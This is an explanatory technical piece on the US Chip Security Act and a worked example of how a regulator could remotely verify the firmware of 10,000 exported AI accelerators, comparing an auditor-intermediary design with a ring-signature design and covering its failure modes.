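The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on securing exported AI chips, aims to stop smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported. According to the report, the committee's version does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and it allows some existing security practices to count.

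The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections are one option. Rehman objects that inspections with advance warning would let an owner move chips before the inspectors arrive.

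Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations and location signals as other options. An attestation here is a company's own declaration, not a signed report from a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the requirements.

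The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the responsible committee chairs had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The defence bill was also to include the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales, and the Match Act, which restricts exports of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

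The Chip Security Act, as these reports describe it, concerns chip location and does not require property-based attestation. Its definition of a mechanism is broad enough that the Commerce Department could accept such attestation. A regulator that relied on location signals would want evidence that nobody had altered the software sending them, and a property certificate could cover that software. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. If the part of the software that reports location runs on the host, the GPU's own attestation report will not show whether the owner has modified that part.

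## A worked design for a regulator checking a fleet of accelerators

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a regulator has registered 10,000 accelerators that belong to one operator. The regulator wants assurance that each chip runs firmware with an auditor-approved usage counter, which records how much work the chip has done. The operator agrees to the check but does not want to disclose its firmware versions, because they would show which machines lack recent security patches.

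The accelerator's firmware, the driver on the host and the management controller's firmware all affect the counter. The management controller is a small separate computer in the server that staff use to restart the machine and install updates. With six versions of the accelerator firmware, four of the driver and three of the controller firmware in circulation, there are 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations. The auditor approves 40 of them.

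### Writing the property

"Has a usage counter" is too vague to test. The regulator could write a profile with five requirements:

1. The counter goes up by one for every second in which the chip's arithmetic units are active.
2. No command from the driver or the management controller can lower, pause or reset it.
3. It keeps its value through restarts, power cuts and firmware updates.
4. The chip signs the current value together with the regulator's nonce.
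5. Every approved release reports the value in the same format.

The common format protects the operator. If one release counted in seconds and another in minutes, the readings would give away the release.

### Having the firmware evaluated

The auditor reviews the 13 component versions and then tests how they work together. Suppose two of the six firmware releases let the driver pause the counter. This rules out 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations and leaves 48. The oldest driver can also reset the counter through either of the two older controller versions, which rules out another 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 and leaves 40. Testing every pair of versions would take 24 + 18 + 12 = 54 tests and would reveal the reset.

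Two consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days auditing Caliptra, and the firm reported 26 vulnerabilities. It found a new issue while checking the fixes, so one pass had not found everything. At that rate, reviewing 13 component versions would take 390 person-days, although reviews of later versions should be shorter because they concentrate on the changes.

### Getting three measurements into one report

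The example assumes that the accelerator's signed report covers the driver and the management controller, but an Nvidia GPU's report covers neither by itself. The CPU has to attest the driver. The developer in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* suggested doing this with IMA, a Linux feature that hashes files before the system uses them, or dm-verity, which checks a disk against a hash tree.

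The driver also needs its own measurement, because a hash of the whole virtual machine would differ between customers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel's TDX has four registers for measurements of software that loads after the virtual machine starts. A designer could reserve one of them for the driver.

Nvidia gives the management controller a separate root of trust, with its own signing key, in the GB200 switch trays that hold the chips connecting GPUs. If the servers in the example work the same way, a different key signs each of the three measurements. An IETF draft defines a combined result for a TDX virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs, but a designer would have to add the controller to it.

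An intermediary can check three separate reports. For a ring signature, one trusted component has to gather the measurements and turn them into a single number:

1. The accelerator's root of trust passes the regulator's nonce to the CPU and to the controller's root of trust.
2. The CPU signs a quote that covers the driver, and the controller's root of trust signs a report on the controller's firmware.
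3. The accelerator's root of trust checks both signatures and confirms that both keys belong to its own server.
4. It hashes the three measurements together into one 256-bit configuration value.

The accelerator's vendor would have to add this procedure to the chip's firmware, along with the command that commits to the result.

### Publishing the list and sending nonces

At the start of each month, the auditor publishes a signed and dated list of the 40 approved configuration values, which takes up 40 × 32 = 1,280 bytes. The regulator then generates a separate 32-byte nonce for every chip, for a total of 320 kilobytes each time it checks the fleet.

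One of the switch-tray interfaces that Nvidia describes makes the nonce optional, and the management controller generates one if the request omits it. The regulator therefore has to check that each report contains the nonce it sent.

If the operator knows when a check is coming, it can install approved firmware just beforehand. The regulator should therefore send nonces at random times and set a reply deadline too short for a chip to install different firmware and restart. If a chip runs unapproved firmware for a tenth of the month, each random check has a 10% chance of catching it. Weekly checks, about four a month, would catch such a chip 1 − 0.9^4 = 34% of the time, while daily checks at unpredictable hours would catch it 1 − 0.9^30 = 96% of the time.

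### Producing and verifying the proofs

With the auditor as intermediary, the operator sends the auditor each chip's reports over an encrypted channel. The auditor checks the signatures and nonces, checks whether the measurements are on the list, and signs a statement listing the chips that passed. The GPU report that Gu and colleagues describe has 64 hashes. At 48 bytes each, the auditor would receive about 31 megabytes of hashes per round, plus certificates and the reports on the other two components.

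With a ring signature, the chip signs a commitment to its configuration value and the host proves that the value is on the list. On a 256-bit elliptic curve, the ring signature takes 41 × 32 = 1,312 bytes per chip, or about 13 megabytes for the fleet. The commitment takes 33 bytes and a P-384 signature takes 96 bytes, which raises the fleet total to about 14 megabytes.

The regulator verifies each proof as follows.

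1. It looks up the chip's registered public key and checks the signature on the commitment and nonce.
2. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent to that chip.
3. It checks the ring signature against the current list.
4. It marks the chip as present, and at the deadline counts how many of the 10,000 it has marked.

The chained ring signature, which avoids the forgery in the 2008 design, needs about 80 multiplications of curve points for 40 entries, or about 800,000 for the fleet. A processor core that does 10,000 a second would finish in about 80 seconds.

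| | Auditor as intermediary | Ring signature |
|---|---|---|
| Who outside the operator sees the versions | The auditor | Nobody |
| How a dishonest auditor could pass a bad chip | By signing a false result | By adding a bad configuration to the public list |
| Changes to the accelerator | None, if the auditor accepts separate reports | A commitment command and a way to gather measurements |
| Data for one round | About 31 megabytes of GPU hashes, sent to the auditor | About 14 megabytes, sent to the regulator |
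| What a failure reveals | The auditor can see which component failed | The regulator gets no valid proof and no reason |

Data volume and computing time give no reason to prefer either design. The ring-signature design gives a dishonest auditor fewer opportunities to cheat because its approvals are public. But the auditor-based design could start with hardware that already signs the necessary reports, while the ring-signature design can't be used until the vendor supports it.

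### What the regulator can still work out

If all 40 combinations were equally common, the regulator could guess a chip's combination correctly 2.5% of the time. Real fleets are much more uniform. If the regulator knows that 95% of the fleet runs one combination, it can guess that combination for every chip and be correct for 9,500 of them, whatever cryptography the operator uses. The proofs still hide which 500 chips are different, which is useful to the operator because those may be the ones that lack the latest patches.

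The regulator can use public documents to work out which combination is most likely. Vendors ship firmware in packages, and Nvidia's *Version 25.02.6*, the release notes for one DGX B200 package, lists the GPU firmware and management-controller versions in that package. If each of the four acceptable firmware releases in the example comes with one controller version and can run with any of the four drivers, at most 4 × 4 = 16 of the 40 combinations are in normal use. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the drivers Nvidia supports with each GPU firmware release. If each release supports two of the four drivers, eight combinations remain.

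Update dates narrow the choice further. Nvidia's *BaseOS 9 Release Notes* says that upgrades always install the newest version of every component, and listed driver 595.91.07 as current on 31 August 2026. Cloud companies publish similar details about their own systems. Google Cloud's *Container-Optimized OS Release Notes* (2025) announced on 3 December 2025 that driver 580.105.08 had become the default for all GPU types. Cerrato (2026) wrote in *August 28, 2026*, the weekly release notes of the research platform Terra, that new computing environments would start with Nvidia's R580 drivers and that users of older ones would have to recreate them to get the update. In the example, a regulator that knew the driver would be left with at most four combinations.

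According to Nvidia's compatibility page, servers with version 1.8.0 or later of its HGX Hopper firmware cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Once the regulator has established that a server runs 1.8.0, it can permanently rule out the older releases on that server.

A chip's behaviour can also reveal its firmware version. According to Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*, that package fixed a fault that made some GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous operation. A GPU that hangs this way probably has older firmware. Suppose the regulator considers the old and new releases equally likely, and half the chips with the old release hang within 70 days. If a chip runs for 70 days without hanging, the probability that it has the new release rises from one half to two thirds.

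If the operator sells access to a model, the model's answers may provide more evidence. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) identified the type of GPU from a model's outputs with 83.9% to 100% accuracy in a white-box setting, where the tester can access the model's internals. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs only chat responses and aims to identify the hardware, the serving program and the attention code. The tester must know the model and its hidden instructions, and must have comparable systems on which to train a classifier. Identifying a firmware release would probably be harder than identifying hardware or serving software, but a driver update that changes a model's speed or rounding errors could leave similar traces.

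The operator can reduce some of these leaks by restarting every server in each maintenance period, even those that get no update. It can do less when nearly all servers run the same firmware version, because running more versions to make guessing harder would leave some servers with worse firmware.

### Handling a flaw found in the middle of the month

On the 14th, a researcher reports that one of the four acceptable firmware releases has a bug that lets a driver pause the counter. The auditor's next list drops the ten approved combinations that include this release, which leaves 30 entries and shrinks the ring part of the proof to 31 × 32 = 992 bytes. If the flawed release is the one that 95% of the fleet runs, about 9,500 chips would fail as soon as the new list took effect. The regulator could keep using the old list until the 28th to give the operator time to update.

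During those two weeks, the regulator should not request proofs against both lists, because it could compare the results and learn exactly which chips an attacker could exploit. Switching the whole fleet to the new list on the 28th avoids this.

The regulator still needs to know how serious the problem is. An auditor acting as intermediary can report how many chips are affected without naming them, but ring signatures don't provide that total. The counter readings from before the update are also doubtful. If the regulator has kept the signed commitments, the operator can use the repaired revocation protocol to prove which chips were not running the flawed release when they signed. The regulator can then limit its investigation to the rest.

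### How each failure would show

| Failure | What the regulator sees | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chip | No answer by the deadline | Send another nonce, then inspect |
| Stale nonce | A valid signature on the wrong nonce | Reject the report and send a new nonce |
| Report relayed from another chip | The wrong public key | Reject the report and inspect both chips |
| Approved image with a flaw | Nothing, because every check succeeds | Change the list once someone finds the flaw |
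| Auditor approves a bad release | Nothing | Commission a second audit and compare counters with electricity use |
| Auditor publishes a wrong hash | Many honest chips fail at once | Correct the list |

A chip that does not respond may be broken, in transit or stolen, or its operator may have put unapproved firmware on it and chosen not to let it respond. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart remotely, so it needs a rule for how long a chip may go without responding before an inspector visits.

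Audited firmware can contain serious flaws for years. Without access to the source code, Nvidia's offensive security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a management-controller package that many data-centre servers use, and wrote nine working exploits. A device running that package would pass attestation as long as the package stayed on the approved list.

The regulator can use a site's electricity consumption to check the auditor without relying on attestation. If the site draws enough power to run all its chips at full load but the counters record only half the work the chips would do at that load, either the counters are wrong or the site has other equipment that needs explaining.

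The regulator should also expect false alarms. On certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently disabling a memory channel. Nvidia warns that this changes the chip's measurements and can make attestation fail with drivers older than r550.127.05, although nobody has tampered with the chip. If repairs changed the configuration value in the example, the auditor would have to list a second value for each combination. The list would grow to 80 entries and the ring part of the proof to 81 × 32 = 2,592 bytes. A more compact solution is to leave the state of the memory channels out of the configuration value, provided that this state can't affect the counter.

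Updates can also cause brief failures. Nvidia expects the two connecting chips in a switch tray to run the same firmware except for short periods when only one has been updated. A server in the example might similarly have a new driver and an old controller for a few minutes. If that combination is not on the list, the operator should finish the update and ask for another nonce.

### Relayed reports

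In the simplest relay, the operator forwards a nonce meant for one chip to another, healthy chip. The regulator notices because the design reveals which chip's key signed the answer. If signatures were fully anonymous, one healthy chip could answer all 10,000 nonces undetected.

A harder case is a server that combines reports from different machines. A server with an approved accelerator but a modified driver might present a CPU quote from another server whose driver is approved. Each signature is genuine. Rezabek and colleagues call a related attack on cloud servers a mix-and-match proxy attack. In this section's example, the accelerator's root of trust prevents the substitution by checking that the CPU and controller belong to its own server. If an intermediary checks separate reports instead, it needs a register of which components belong together, and each report should contain the nonce.

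Attestation also does not show where a chip is. If the operator moves a registered accelerator to another country and forwards its messages, its answers remain valid. Response times give only a rough limit on how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's round-trip response time normally varies by 5 milliseconds, a move of 500 kilometres could go unnoticed.

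Rezabek and colleagues address the location problem by linking a virtual machine's quote to a TPM in the same server. The data centre's owner certifies the TPM, and the verifier trusts the owner to prevent physical attacks because the owner's reputation depends on it. A regulator cannot rely on the owner, who may be the operator it is checking. The regulator could instead certify the TPMs when it registers the servers, and seal the cases.

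Seals matter because attackers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. Rezabek and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on the memory connection using equipment that costs less than $1,000. An operator with a CPU's key could sign a false quote for any driver, and no remote check would detect it. Physical inspections provide some protection. If the operator has tampered with 100 of the 10,000 accelerators or their servers, inspecting 300 accelerators at random gives about a 95% chance of including at least one affected accelerator, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

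### When a confidentiality agreement would do as well

The operator could send its ordinary reports to the auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor would tell the regulator which chips passed. This is binary attestation to the auditor, and it gives the regulator the same information as the intermediary design. Firmware reviewers are used to such agreements. Atredis Partners, which conducts S.A.F.E. reviews, offers to sign one before work begins.

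For the example fleet, this would work as well as a ring signature if the operator trusts the auditor to keep its records secret, the regulator trusts the auditor to report results honestly, and the operator wants to hide the versions only from the regulator. Poritz and colleagues considered binary attestation practical for networks with a few stable configurations, and a list of 40 approved combinations is short.

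The agreement should require the auditor to delete each report after checking it and to give the regulator only passes, failures and totals. The auditor could keep a hash of each report as a record of what it checked, provided the report includes the nonce and the nonce stays secret from anyone who obtains the hashes.

A contract protects less well if a court or government can force the auditor to hand over its records, or if an intruder steals reports before the auditor deletes them. Either would expose the 500 chips that differ from the rest of the fleet. An operator in one country whose auditor is in a rival country might reasonably refuse the arrangement. The regulator also has reason to refuse it if the operator chooses and pays the auditor. In those cases the ring signature is worth the change to the chip, as long as both sides can still agree on who compiles the list.
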